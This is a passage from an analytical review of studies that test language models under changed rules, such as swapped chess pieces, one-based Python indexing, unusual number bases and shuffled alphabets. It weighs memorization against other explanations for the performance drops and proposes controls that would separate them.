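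Illegal moves remained more common in random positions than in near-familiar ones even when the player was not in check, so checks do not fully explain the difference. The near-familiar positions have almost all the pieces and few checks, much like the familiar ones, yet GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves in 21% of them. This is probably the study's best evidence that success in familiar openings depended partly on recall. A model that has memorized an opening move can play it legally without working out whether the rules allow it.

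Claude's 72% illegal-move rate in random positions partly reflects a limit on answer length. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and in 200 of the 500 positions it reached the limit after writing out its reasoning first, against instructions. They counted cut-off answers without a legal move as illegal. Excluding all the cut-off answers lowers the rate to 54.3%. Claude and Gemini also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these scores do not show how they would perform with more reasoning.

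When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, the gap between its average loss in random and familiar positions shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287, but the ratio between the two losses grew. The loss was about 16 times as high in random positions as in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as high with moderate reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning widened the relative gap. The ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions was already so small that reducing it further had a large effect on the ratio.

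Ratios of this kind are hard to interpret. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, had average losses between 4 and 54 centipawns, depending on the type of position. Its highest average was about 14 times its lowest, although it had never studied a human game. It made no illegal moves, but it is a poor standard for language models in this respect, because a chess engine generates the legal moves and chooses among them.

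### Models trained to play chess

Some researchers have trained language models on chess and taken high puzzle scores as a sign that the models understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this reasoning with KinGPT, a small model that cannot hold a conversation or explain a move. It has 25 million parameters and was trained only on chess positions paired with their best moves.

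Tang compared KinGPT with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training RedPajama, a general language model, on chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites. The test used 600 positions from 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate within three moves. The scores are for a single attempt at each position.

| Model | Chess training | Best move (%) | Legal move (%) |
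|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT | 13.4 million positions from puzzles and computer games | 84.6 | 99.5 |
| KinGPT | 13.3 million positions from puzzles | 81.7 | 98.5 |
| KinGPT | 54,681 positions from computer games | 2.2 | 28.3 |
| ChessGPT-Base | Games, puzzles and text about chess | 27.9 | 83.7 |
| RedPajama | No special training | 1.2 | 19.3 |

KinGPT's results show that a model can get a high score on chess puzzles without being able to discuss or explain chess. Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's puzzle training data, so the results do not show that it had stored the answers. It must have learned something that carries over to new puzzles, though the test puzzles came from the same database as the training puzzles and probably shared many of their patterns.

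The version trained only on computer games made a legal move in 28.3% of the puzzle positions. Tang concludes that legal play depends mainly on the kind of positions in the training data. But this version was also trained on about 244 times fewer positions than the one trained on puzzles, and those positions were repeated many times. Repeating a small set of examples encourages memorization, whatever kind of positions it contains. To separate the two explanations, Tang would need to train on equal numbers of puzzle and game positions and test each model on both.

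Tang also compared KinGPT with C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that explains its moves in words, from *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026). Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time and C1-4B 53.6%. The two models solved different samples of puzzles, and Tang elsewhere gives C1-4B's published average as 48.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

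The effect of one added sentence is more directly relevant to tests with changed rules. Without changing any rules, Tang told the models how many moves away checkmate was, which is true and should help. RedPajama's share of legal moves fell from 19.3% to 3.1%, while that of OpenLLaMA, a similar model trained on the same text, rose from 5.5% to 20.0%. A prompt that describes changed rules also adds sentences to the default prompt, so the extra text could cause part of a drop in performance. However, these are old models that were not trained to follow instructions, and newer ones are probably less sensitive.

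None of Tang's tests changes a rule of chess. KinGPT could not be given such a test, because its input is a chess position and it cannot read instructions. If its designers moved the knights and bishops, its input would just be an unusual position.

### Playing a whole game under changed rules

Judging an opening or picking a card is much simpler than playing a full game, where a model has to remember the new rule on every turn and choose moves that are good under it, not merely legal. A limited search for work on chess variants found no test of this kind, but it did not cover Chess960 or altered tic-tac-toe, where such tests may exist. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on a chess-like game with new rules of movement, but the models have to infer the rules instead of reading them.

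The strongest recent models are good enough at ordinary chess for such a test to be worthwhile. GPT-5 scored between 68% and 100%, and Gemini 3 Pro between 68% and 92%, on most puzzle types in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. Complete games are harder. Pleiss and colleagues describe LLM Chess, a 2025 benchmark in which more than 50 models played full games against an opponent that moved at random. Although the models could ask for a list of legal moves, even the best at the time had trouble finishing games or winning consistently.

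Chess960 would be a natural next step from Wu and colleagues' experiment. The pieces move as usual, apart from a special castling rule, and engines can evaluate the positions. A researcher could let a model play the first ten moves from the usual start and from several shuffled ones, then compare illegal moves and average loss in engine evaluation. The comparison should reveal any advantage the model gets from having memorized openings from the usual start.

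The share of games that a model finishes would be a poor measure because small errors accumulate, as they can in a long ThonPy program. If errors are independent, a model whose moves are legal 99% of the time will play 40 moves without an illegal one in about 67% of games. At 97%, that falls to about 30%, so a two-point drop in the rate of legal moves would lower the share of games finished by about 37 points.

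Tic-tac-toe allows a cleaner test of a changed rule, because a computer can work out the best move in every position. Suppose that three in a row loses instead of wins. If a player has two marks in a row and the third square is empty, filling that square would win the ordinary game but now loses immediately. A model that fills it has almost certainly applied the old rule, so each such error is far more informative than a wrong "yes" or "no" about an opening.

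As with ThonPy, the researcher would have to leave out positions where the same move is best under both rules. For example, the centre is a good first move in both ordinary and reversed tic-tac-toe. In the reversed game, a player who starts there can answer every move with the square directly opposite and never lose. A model therefore cannot master the reversed game just by choosing moves that would be bad in the ordinary one.

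## Which domain shows the largest drop?

GPT-4 lost the most points when it had to predict what programs print in ThonPy, the version of Python that counts from one. Measured against guessing, it lost the most in chess. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on the programming, logic and game tasks, in per cent:

| Task | Items | Usual rules | Changed rules | Drop (points) | Chance level | Share retained |
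|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs | 113 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | about 0 | 34 |
| Writing programs | 53 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 | about 0 | 49 |
| SET | 100 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 39.0 | 10 | 57 |
| Chess openings | 400 | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Logic | 81 | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 | 33 | 75 |

GPT-4 wrote out a chain of thought in every task except writing programs, which the researchers tested only without one.

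### Why chess moves from fourth place to first

Guessing whether a chess opening is legal gives 50% accuracy, so only the points above 50 are evidence of skill. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on the usual board, which is 37.8 points above chance. With the knights and bishops swapped, it scored 53.6%, or 3.6 points above chance, which is about 10% of its original margin.

The raw drop in chess could not have exceeded 37.8 points unless GPT-4 had done worse than guessing, while the drop in running programs could have been as large as 73.5 points. The ranking by raw points therefore depends heavily on the format of the questions.

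A similar distortion can occur within one domain. When a mathematical rule changed in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, the two models kept nearly the same share of their default scores (55% and 56%), which is a fair comparison if guessing would score close to zero. Measured in points, the larger model looks more fragile because it lost 33.6 and the smaller one lost 28.2.

The share retained is only as accurate as the estimate of chance. Some HumanEval functions return only True or False, so guessing is right about half the time on those. If a quarter of the 113 test cases were like this, guessing would score about 12.5%, and GPT-4 would have kept 20% of its advantage in running programs instead of 34%.

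### How much of the ranking is sampling error?

GPT-4's chess score under the changed setup is not clearly better than guessing, because a model that guessed every answer would score at least as well about once in 13 attempts. The true share retained could be anywhere from zero to about 22%.

The logic score comes from only 81 problems, so it has a standard error of about 4 points, which puts the share retained between roughly 62% and 88%. The same calculation gives 22% to 45% for running programs and 46% to 67% for SET. Sampling error is therefore fairly unlikely to change the order of these four tasks. Writing programs has only 53 problems, so it could rank almost anywhere in the middle.

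The ranking by raw points is less certain. Logic clearly has the smallest drop, but the drops in running programs, writing programs and SET are too close to rank with samples of this size.

### Other measures, other rankings

Someone who wants to rely on a model may care more about how often it is wrong. GPT-4 made 1 error on the 81 original logic problems and 14 on the rewritten ones, or 14 times as many. Its errors increased by a factor of about 3.8 in chess, 3.4 in writing programs and 2.8 in running them. SET has no ratio because GPT-4 made no errors under the usual rule. By this measure, logic shows the largest change instead of the smallest.

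That ratio is fragile, since a second error on the original problems would have halved it. Errors on those problems were also unlikely because GPT-4's beliefs about the world already gave the right answers. Still, a drop of 16 points from a nearly perfect score is a large loss of reliability.

The ranking also depends on whether GPT-4 used a chain of thought. Without one, its score in SET fell from 100% to 21%. That 79-point drop is by far the largest of the five, up from third with a chain of thought. GPT-4 kept only 12% of its advantage over guessing in SET and none in chess, where it scored exactly 50%. It kept the smallest share in chess with or without a chain of thought.

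The other three models do not all follow GPT-4's order. GPT-3.5 lost only 11 points in chess, its smallest drop, because it had scored only 60% on the usual board. It kept 27% of its advantage on logic with a chain of thought but 36% on writing programs, so logic was not its most robust task. Claude scored 17% on the rewritten logic problems, which is worse than guessing among three answers. The share of its advantage that a model keeps means little if the model could barely do the task under the usual rules.

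### Common variants and rare ones

One possible explanation for the ranking is that models do better under altered rules that they have met more often in training. Wu and colleagues' clearest evidence for such an effect comes from addition in different number bases. Programmers often use base 8 and base 16, but hardly anyone uses base 9 or base 11. These are GPT-4's scores, in per cent:

| Numbers and way of answering | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
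|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, direct | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Two digits, chain of thought | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Three digits, chain of thought | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| Four digits, chain of thought | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Adding in base 8 and adding in base 9 are almost the same task, yet GPT-4's direct scores differ by 59 points. GPT-4 also did better in base 16 than in base 11, although base 16 has six digits that base ten lacks and base 11 has only one. If the difficulty of the sums or the distance from base ten had mattered most, GPT-4 should have done better in base 11.

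The advantage of base 16 over base 11 disappears when the numbers have four digits. Short sums in base 16 may appear in training text often enough for a model to learn some of them, while any particular four-digit sum is very rare. Alternatively, both scores may have been too close to zero to show a difference.

In another of the study's tasks, the researchers redefined the compass directions and had the model give the coordinates of objects in a room. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 71% when north and south were swapped and 23% when east and west were. Both changes reverse one axis, so they should be equally hard. Wu and colleagues suggest that the north–south swap had appeared in GPT-4's training data, because some graphics libraries measure height up from the bottom of the image and others measure down from the top. But Claude did better on the east–west swap, with 71% against 50%,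 so familiarity does not explain every result.

Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, offer a similar comparison. According to *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), decoding takes the same abilities whatever the size of the shift. But *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common in puzzles and textbooks, and worse on the rest. Because the alphabet wraps around, a shift of 13 moves letters the farthest, so the size of the shift doesn't explain why the rarer ones were harder.

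The effect was weaker in OpenAI's o1 but still present. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that five earlier models were much more accurate on common versions of several tasks than on rare ones, while o1 was about equally accurate on both. But when the researchers made the sorting task harder, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

All these studies use general knowledge to infer what is common, since the companies do not publish their training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this by training models from scratch and controlling how often a task appears. When only the frequency differed between runs, models learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learned the rare tasks much better than smaller ones did. Models also learned a task less well when the researchers put longer gaps between batches of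 examples while keeping the overall frequency the same.

These experiments make it likely that how common a variant is in text causes part of the difference between variants of the same task. It explains much less of the ranking of domains. One-based indexing is very common in text, because MATLAB and R use it, yet GPT-4's drop on running ThonPy programs was second only to its drop on chess. The altered SET rule is probably almost absent from text, yet GPT-4 kept more than half of its advantage on that task.

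A defender of the explanation could reply that one-based indexing is rare in Python-like code, even though it is not rare in general. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation depend on how finely we divide the training data. Without a count of how often each combination occurs, we could make the explanation fit almost any ranking.

### Distance from the default

Models might also do better when a variant is closer to the usual version. The results for number bases count against this, since bases 9 and 11 are the closest to ten but gave some of the lowest scores. For guitars and ukuleles with altered tunings, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell, though not consistently, as the tuning moved further from the standard one. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 placed 12.5% to 24.2% of guitar chords correctly after a small change to one string, and 10.0% after changes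 to two.

Familiarity also seems to matter when no rule changes. GPT-4 did better on logic problems whose premises it judged true, and Pleiss and colleagues found that models made more illegal chess moves as positions became less familiar.

Comparing domains is harder because there is no common unit for how far each variant departs from the original. The chess variant moves 8 of the 32 pieces, and the SET variant changes the rule for one of four attributes. Each changes a quarter of the total, but GPT-4 kept 10% of its advantage in chess and 57% in SET. In the logic task, the researchers rewrote almost four premises per problem on average, which sounds like a larger change than either, yet GPT-4 lost the least. Any ranking by size of change would depend on an arbitrary choice of what to count.

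### Shortcuts back to the usual version

Logic is the only one of the five tasks that a model could solve by replacing words and then applying the usual rules. GPT-4 kept the largest share of its advantage on that task, as we would expect if it used this shortcut.

However, the explanation doesn't cover the other four tasks, which range from 10% to 57%. A model also won't necessarily take a shortcut that exists. An operator swap is easy to undo, but in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Llama-3.3 70B kept only about 4% of its default performance when operators were swapped. Logic also differs from the other tasks because it changes facts instead of rules and because the researchers selected its problems based on GPT-4's beliefs.

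### How many steps does the changed rule affect?

GPT-4's loss in running programs was about what independent errors over eleven uses of the new rule would produce, if it applied the rule as reliably as it did in the comprehension checks. The same rough estimate is possible for three of the other tasks:

- **Logic:** GPT-4 passed 97.4% of the checks. With almost four changed premises per problem, it should have kept about 90%. It kept 75%.
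- **SET:** It passed 96% of the checks, each of which applied the complete rule once. It should have kept about 96% but kept 57%.
- **Chess:** It passed every check, so it should have lost nothing. It kept 10%.

The number of steps might therefore explain the loss in running programs, but it explains the losses in the two games poorly. This is partly because of the checks, since the one for chess covered only the pieces' starting positions.

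Within a single task, the number of steps matters more clearly. If GPT-4's errors in adding were independent from column to column, its accuracy on four-digit sums would be the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. For base 9, this predicts 15%, and GPT-4 scored 14.6%. For bases 8, 11 and 16, it predicts 36%, 32% and 55%, and GPT-4 scored 24%, 9% and 9%. Lengthening the sums therefore lowered accuracy at least as much as independent errors would, and usually much more.

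None of these explanations predicts the ranking. How common a variant is and how many steps it takes both help predict which variant of the same task will be harder. But the five tasks differ in too many ways for either factor to explain why performance dropped more in chess than in logic.

### Do good default scores predict good counterfactual scores?

GPT-4 scored lower under the changed rules, but the tasks with higher scores under the usual rules mostly had higher scores under the new rules too. Wu and colleagues found this correlation in several tasks when they varied the difficulty. In SET, for example, GPT-4's scores under both sets of rules fell as it had to find more of the cards.

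The pattern also holds across most of the models. In writing programs, GPT-4 did best under both conventions, followed by GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. GPT-4's two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.92 across the five tasks in the first table, but this is weak evidence because there are only five tasks and their chance levels differ.

Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests remain useful, because a model that does well on them will usually do relatively well on a variant. They also take the correlation between the two sets of scores as a sign that some of the models' ability carries over. Both conclusions are plausible, but a correlation does not limit the size of the drop. If every score fell by half, the correlation would be perfect. Some items are harder than others under any rules, so some correlation would appear even if a model used separate procedures for the two conditions.

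In base-ten addition, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 83.4% as the numbers grew from two digits to four, while in the other bases it fell by more than half. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline to memorization, since longer sums should be no harder for a model that has stored the answers. But the accuracy of a nearly perfect adder would also decline slowly. If its errors in each column were independent, its accuracy would fall from 98.2% to only about 96%, a smaller drop than GPT-4's, so the slow decline in base ten does not require stored sums.

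The correlation occasionally reverses. In the compass-direction task, GPT-4 had the best default score with a chain of thought, 98%, but fell the furthest. When the researchers rotated the directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4 scored 9%, while PaLM-2 rose from its default of 84% to 91%. The two models may have learned different conventions from different training data. Wu and colleagues also mention inverse scaling, the pattern seen in the tests with swapped Python names.

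### What a fair comparison needs

To rank domains fairly, researchers would have to test the same models in each domain, with the same way of answering, and match the difficulty of the default and changed versions. Choosing problems on which a model scores about 90% in every domain would give scores the same room to fall, but the new rule could still add more work in some domains than in others. The altered SET rule, for instance, leaves two possible cards where the usual rule leaves one.

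The changes should also be similar in depth. Each item could depend on the new rule exactly once. A program would contain one index whose meaning changes, an argument would have one false premise, and a chess question would involve one displaced piece. Researchers could then increase the number of these changes to two, four and eight in each domain and measure how quickly the scores fall.

The answers should have the same format in every domain, ideally one that makes guessing almost useless. For example, a researcher could ask for every square that a particular knight can reach, instead of asking whether an opening is legal. The test would then also need fewer questions. Suppose a model scores 90% under the default rules in two domains and, when the rules change, keeps 50% of its advantage over guessing in one and 60% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the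 usual significance level, a researcher needs about 500 open-ended questions per domain, or about 2,000 yes-or-no questions. None of Wu and colleagues' five tasks has as many as 500 questions.

### Benchmarks that cover several domains

Ma, Du and colleagues tested many models on new rules in five categories, with 25 rules in each category and ten questions for every rule. Their benchmark, *KOR-Bench* (2024), states each rule in the prompt and adapts it so that it should not appear in ordinary training data. These are the scores of three models from 2024, in per cent:

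| Category | What is new | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The facts of a fictional world | 92.0 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| Operation | Mathematical symbols | 86.0 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Logic | Logical rules and concepts | 52.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| Cipher | Steps for encoding and decoding | 42.8 | 33.2 | 82.8 |
| Puzzle | Rules of puzzles and word games | 16.8 | 14.8 | 36.8 |

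The order of the domains depends on the model. GPT-4o did better on logic than on ciphers, while o1-preview did much better on ciphers than on logic. A ranking based on one model, like the one for GPT-4, may therefore not hold for another.

KOR-Bench's scores cannot confirm or refute GPT-4's ranking, however, because the benchmark has no default versions of its questions. GPT-4o's 16.8% on puzzles might reflect difficulty with new rules or with puzzles in general. When Ma and colleagues broke some of the hardest ciphers into smaller steps, the models failed almost every time at rotating text or filling a grid by a rule. This suggests that the models have trouble with spatial operations, and they might have had the same trouble under familiar rules.

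For questions about the benchmark's fictional worlds, Ma and colleagues counted how often a model gave the answer that is true in real life. GPT-4o got 8.0% of these questions wrong and gave the real-life answer to 4.8%, so about 60% of its errors matched the real world. For o1-preview, the figure was about 72%. A similar count would be useful in any test of changed rules, because a drop in accuracy doesn't show which errors match the old rule.

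Yang and colleagues tested newer models on domains closer to those in the first table. Their 11 datasets include Wu and colleagues' sums in different bases, programs with changed conventions and arguments with new premises. In one part of the study, seven models had to identify the condition that the question would later change. All seven did best on the arguments, less well on the sums and worst on running programs. GPT-5, for example, scored 89.8, 88.2 and 69.3 out of 100. These scores don't measure the size of a drop, because the models had only to identify the condition, not work out what follows when it changes.

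Two other studies each have part of the design needed to compare domains. *Executable Counterfactuals* tests six models on matched pairs of questions in code and mathematics, but does not change the rules. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* compares normal and special rules in several games, but does not state them in the prompt.

A limited search found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that tests the same models under both usual and changed rules in code, logic and games, with the rules stated in the prompt. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-4's ranking holds for current models. The closest evidence found is for OpenAI's o3-mini, which appears in separate studies of code and logic. On short C\* programs, it lost 37 to 59 points when operators swapped meanings, depending on the notation used for the rules. In Joishy and colleagues' tests, unbelievable conclusions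 barely lowered its score on syllogisms but lowered it by about 15 points on FOLIO. Like GPT-4, o3-mini lost more in code than in logic, but the two studies used different kinds of change and different levels of difficulty, and neither included a game.

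## Could the drop come from something other than memorization?

The seventh note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" is G when the tune is in C major and A when it is in D major. A musician who remembers the tune as positions in a scale knows that this note is the fifth of the scale and can find A directly in D major. Many musicians instead recall the G and transpose it to D major. This extra step gives even someone who knows the tune perfectly another chance to make a mistake.

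In one of the 11 tasks in the 2023 study, models had to give notes from famous melodies in unusual keys. Wu and colleagues concede that a model might do worse there because it recalls the note in the usual key first and then has to shift it, which would make the variant harder. They reply that nobody told the model to work this way. If it starts from the usual key when a direct method is available, that may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key.

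### Is an extra step a sign of memorization?

This reply is only partly right. A model that can reach the variant only by going through the default does depend on the default, but shifting a note works in every key, so this method is not tied to the default condition as memorization is. The reply also makes the memorization hypothesis very hard to refute, because if a drop caused by extra work also counts as memorization, it is hard to imagine a drop that would count against the hypothesis.

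It is better to test whether converting between bases explains the drop, which a researcher could do by asking the model to convert numbers. To add in base nine by way of base ten, a model has to convert two numbers, add them and convert the result back. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 98.2% in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. If it always took this route and its errors were independent, it must have got each of the three conversions right about 73% of the time. If the test showed that it converted 95% of numbers correctly, its score in base nine should be about 84%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the drop.

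The reply also holds only if a direct method exists and takes no more steps than the usual one. That seems true of ThonPy, since counting from one takes no more work than counting from zero, and of the altered chess opening, since a knight on f1 moves by the same rule as a knight on g1. It isn't true of SET, where the new rule leaves two possible cards to look for, whatever method the model uses.

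Differences in difficulty also complicate the study of unfamiliar chess positions, even though the rules never change. The player to move has about 20 legal moves on average in the random positions, compared with 26 in the familiar ones, and is in check far more often in the random positions, so a careless move is more likely to be a mistake. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the positions also differ in material, pawn structure and tactical character, and they claim only that performance is associated with familiarity, not that unfamiliarity alone causes the decline.

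### Counting letters in a shuffled alphabet

A model could also fail a variant because it lacks some minor skill that the usual version doesn't require. The best-known dispute about this concerns letter-string puzzles, which show one string changing and ask for the same change to another. For example, if `a b c d` becomes `a b c e`, most people say `i j k l` becomes `i j k m`. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many of these puzzles. Critics then shuffled the alphabet and put the new order in the prompt. One shuffled alphabet starts with `x y l k w b f z t n` and ends with `p d i c s e`.

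In a reordered alphabet where n comes right after t and s right after c, if `b f z t` becomes `b f z n`, then `p d i c` becomes `p d i s`. The models did much worse on such puzzles.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attribute the drop to poor counting. They argue that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. Without code, it did significantly worse than people on 600 puzzles. With code, which it used mainly to find the positions of letters, its accuracy on 120 puzzles was not significantly different from that of the 196 people in the study.

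However, the two conditions differed in more than access to code. Without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, the model could reason in writing and usually did so at length. When it declined to answer, the researchers reran the puzzle until it did. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the written reasoning. A third condition, with reasoning but no code, would have shown how much.

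Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the premise that these puzzles require counting. A solver can tell that s follows c without knowing that c is the 24th letter. GPT-4 could evidently identify neighboring letters, because in their comprehension check it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. Yet across all the alphabets they tested, it solved only 45% of the simplest puzzles, while people solved 75%.

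They also tested the models on a puzzle that involves no letters. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows a pattern, with one cell left blank. The blank is normally in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random cell or, in a separate test, replaced the digits with other symbols. These are the average scores in per cent:

| Solver | Usual version | Blank in a random cell | Symbols for digits |
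|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the blank was moved, while people's scores did not fall. Trouble with counting letters cannot explain this. A more likely cause is that a blank in the last cell lets a model continue the text, which is what pretraining teaches it to do. Continuing the text works only when the blank comes last, so it fits the definition of memorization well, even though the model had probably never seen these particular grids. All these models are now old, and the study did not let them reason in writing.

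So the puzzles do not require counting, although GPT-4 may still have tried to count. When it could run code, it turned the letters into numbers, so that a string such as `b f z t` became 6, 7, 8, 9. Like the musician, it translated an unfamiliar sequence into a familiar one. The experiment by Webb and colleagues shows that GPT-4 could solve many of these puzzles when it had a reliable way to make this translation, but it does not show that GPT-4 could have solved them directly.

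### Which code and game variants does the argument reach?

A missing skill can explain a drop only if the variant requires the skill and the default version does not. For example, a model can recall which letter follows c in the ordinary alphabet, but in a shuffled alphabet it has to find c in the new order and read the next letter.

Trouble with counting explains little of the drop in ThonPy. Reading the fourth element of a list requires counting whether indexing starts at zero or one, so a model that counts badly should do badly in both cases.

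The argument applies better to C\*, the small language whose rules appear in the prompt. A model can run ordinary C\* programs from its knowledge of C, but when the symbols are altered, it has to find the right definition among dozens of rules, so poor lookup could cause part of the drop. Swapped operators and unknown symbols require the same lookups, however, so poor lookup is unlikely to be the main reason swapped operators usually lowered scores more.

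In chess, too, a model's errors may come from losing track of the board rather than from applying the wrong rule. A model trained on thousands of games may have learned where the pieces usually stand after a few common moves. When the knights and bishops start on different squares, it has to work out the positions from the moves.

In the study of unfamiliar positions, the model had to read the board from a line of text. Pleiss and colleagues point out that familiar positions may reach the model as a few common tokens, while random ones may break into many small fragments. They respond that a model which needs familiar tokens is already relying too much on familiar patterns. Like the reply about the extra step, this doesn't distinguish between misreading where the knight stands and not knowing how a knight moves. Testing the model with a second way of writing down the board would help to tell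 these problems apart.

### Do people also do worse?

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows, from performance, what the person can do with that knowledge when time, memory and attention are limited. Someone who knows how to multiply may still fail to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head. Wu and colleagues take this distinction from Noam Chomsky and apply it to changed rules. They didn't test people, but they hypothesize that people might do worse under a new rule if they had to hurry, though not necessarily if they had plenty of time to think and correct themselves.

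Lewis and Mitchell's results partly support it. On the simplest letter puzzles, people did about as well with shuffled and invented alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' scores fell. But when the puzzles required a further change, such as applying the pattern to a longer string, people's accuracy with invented alphabets fell substantially too. Whether people can cope with an unfamiliar version seems to depend on how hard the original puzzle is.

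For chess, Pleiss and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar position should make a person slower but no more likely to break the rules. They support this with one experiment, from Reingold and Sheridan's *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (2023), which tested 18 experts and 24 novices who knew the rules. Each player saw six four-by-four boards, each with a king and two pieces that might be attacking it, and had to find the one board where both pieces attacked the king. On half of the trials, letters replaced the usual piece symbols.

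Experts averaged 3.6 seconds with the pictures and 4.8 with the letters, and novices averaged 4.9 and 5.5. Both groups made errors on less than 1% of trials with either notation. The chess study therefore reports the result correctly, but the result is weak evidence about random positions. The letters changed only how the pieces looked, as the symbol replacement did in C\*, and the players had 96 practice trials first. The task was also so easy that a modest loss of accuracy might not have shown.

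Reingold and Sheridan contrast changing the notation, which leaves a player's knowledge of chess usable, with arranging the pieces at random, which makes most of that knowledge irrelevant. They trace the change of notation to an earlier eye-movement study, *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001). It found that experts take in a much larger part of the board at a glance than weaker players do, but only when the position is realistic. In experiments from the 1970s, experts were also far better than novices at remembering real positions but no better at remembering random ones.

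Human experts also lose much of their advantage when familiar patterns disappear, and nobody concludes that they never understood the rules. However, these experiments measured memory and perception, not whether players chose legal moves. It is unknown how often people would choose an illegal move in the random positions. Pleiss and colleagues list a human comparison as future work.

Even a complete set of human scores would not settle how difficult a variant is. People who have used base ten all their lives would probably add badly in base nine, but habit could be the cause, as it could be for a model. A fairer comparison would need people equally used to both conditions, such as programmers who work in both Python and R.

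### What a passed comprehension check rules out

In one task in the 2023 study, GPT-4 had to write code that drew an object upside down or turned on its side. As a comprehension check, the drawing also had to include a line along the top, which should end up turned as well. In the examples Wu and colleagues print, GPT-4 turned the line correctly but did not turn the house or the penguin as instructed.

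GPT-4 had clearly read the instruction and knew what it meant for a line. Passing the check therefore rules out the simplest misunderstandings, such as overlooking the new rule or being unable to interpret it at all. As with ThonPy, it does not show that the model will follow the rule throughout a task.

Some checks rule out less than they seem to because they are small. To check whether GPT-4 could find the moved blank in the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell asked it where the blank was in nine versions of one grid, and it was right all nine times. A model that was right only 72% of the time would still get all nine right about once in 20 such checks. Their check on shuffled alphabets is much stronger because it covered nearly every letter of 28 alphabets.

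Wu and colleagues also put up to 16 solved sums before each addition problem. This narrowed the gap between base ten and the other bases, but the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the benefit of adding more examples levelled off. A model that had only misunderstood the phrase "base nine" should have worked out its meaning from 16 correct sums, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of the remaining gap, at least in arithmetic.

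### Have newer models already seen the variants?

All the explanations so far would make a drop look like memorization when it is not. Published tests can also hide memorization. Wu and colleagues warn that some of their variants probably appeared in pretraining text even in 2023, so the drop on a new variant might have been larger. They then released their data, prompts and model responses, which later models may have learned from.

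A model could learn three things from leaked tests. It could memorize the answers to particular questions, which would raise its score without improving its ability. It could learn one variant as a second default, so that it handles ThonPy well but would fail if lists started at two. Or it could learn from many such tests to pay closer attention to unusual instructions, which would be a real improvement. Any of these could explain a small drop on the original test.

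Leaked text can increase the drop as well as reduce it. If a model has memorized answers to the ordinary HumanEval problems, which have been online since 2021, its default score goes up and the drop grows. The responses released with the 2023 study also contain many wrong answers, and a model that learned from those could do worse on the variant. Pleiss and colleagues expect leaks to inflate their own results, since a random position is no longer unfamiliar once a model has seen it. They present this as a hypothesis, because it assumes that seeing a position never harms play.

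New questions would reveal whether a model had memorized answers, but a model that had learned the altered rule in training could still answer them correctly. Detecting that would require new rules. A researcher could run the same programs with indexes that start at one, two and three, so that `"qrstu"[4]` gives t, s and r respectively. Counting from two is no harder than counting from one, but hardly any code does it. If a model did well from one and badly from two and three, its success in ThonPy would owe more to exposure to one-based indexing than to a general grasp of indexing.

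### Controls that would separate the explanations

No single control deals with all of these possibilities. The table lists one for each:

| Possible cause of the drop | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The variant takes more work | Give the model a task under the usual rules that requires the same work | The score falls on this task too |
| The model translates to the default and back | Test the translation by itself | Translation errors are frequent enough to account for the drop |
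| The model lacks a minor skill | Supply the skill in both conditions | The drop shrinks |
| The model misreads or forgets the rule | Put short check questions between the steps of the task | Wrong steps follow failed checks |

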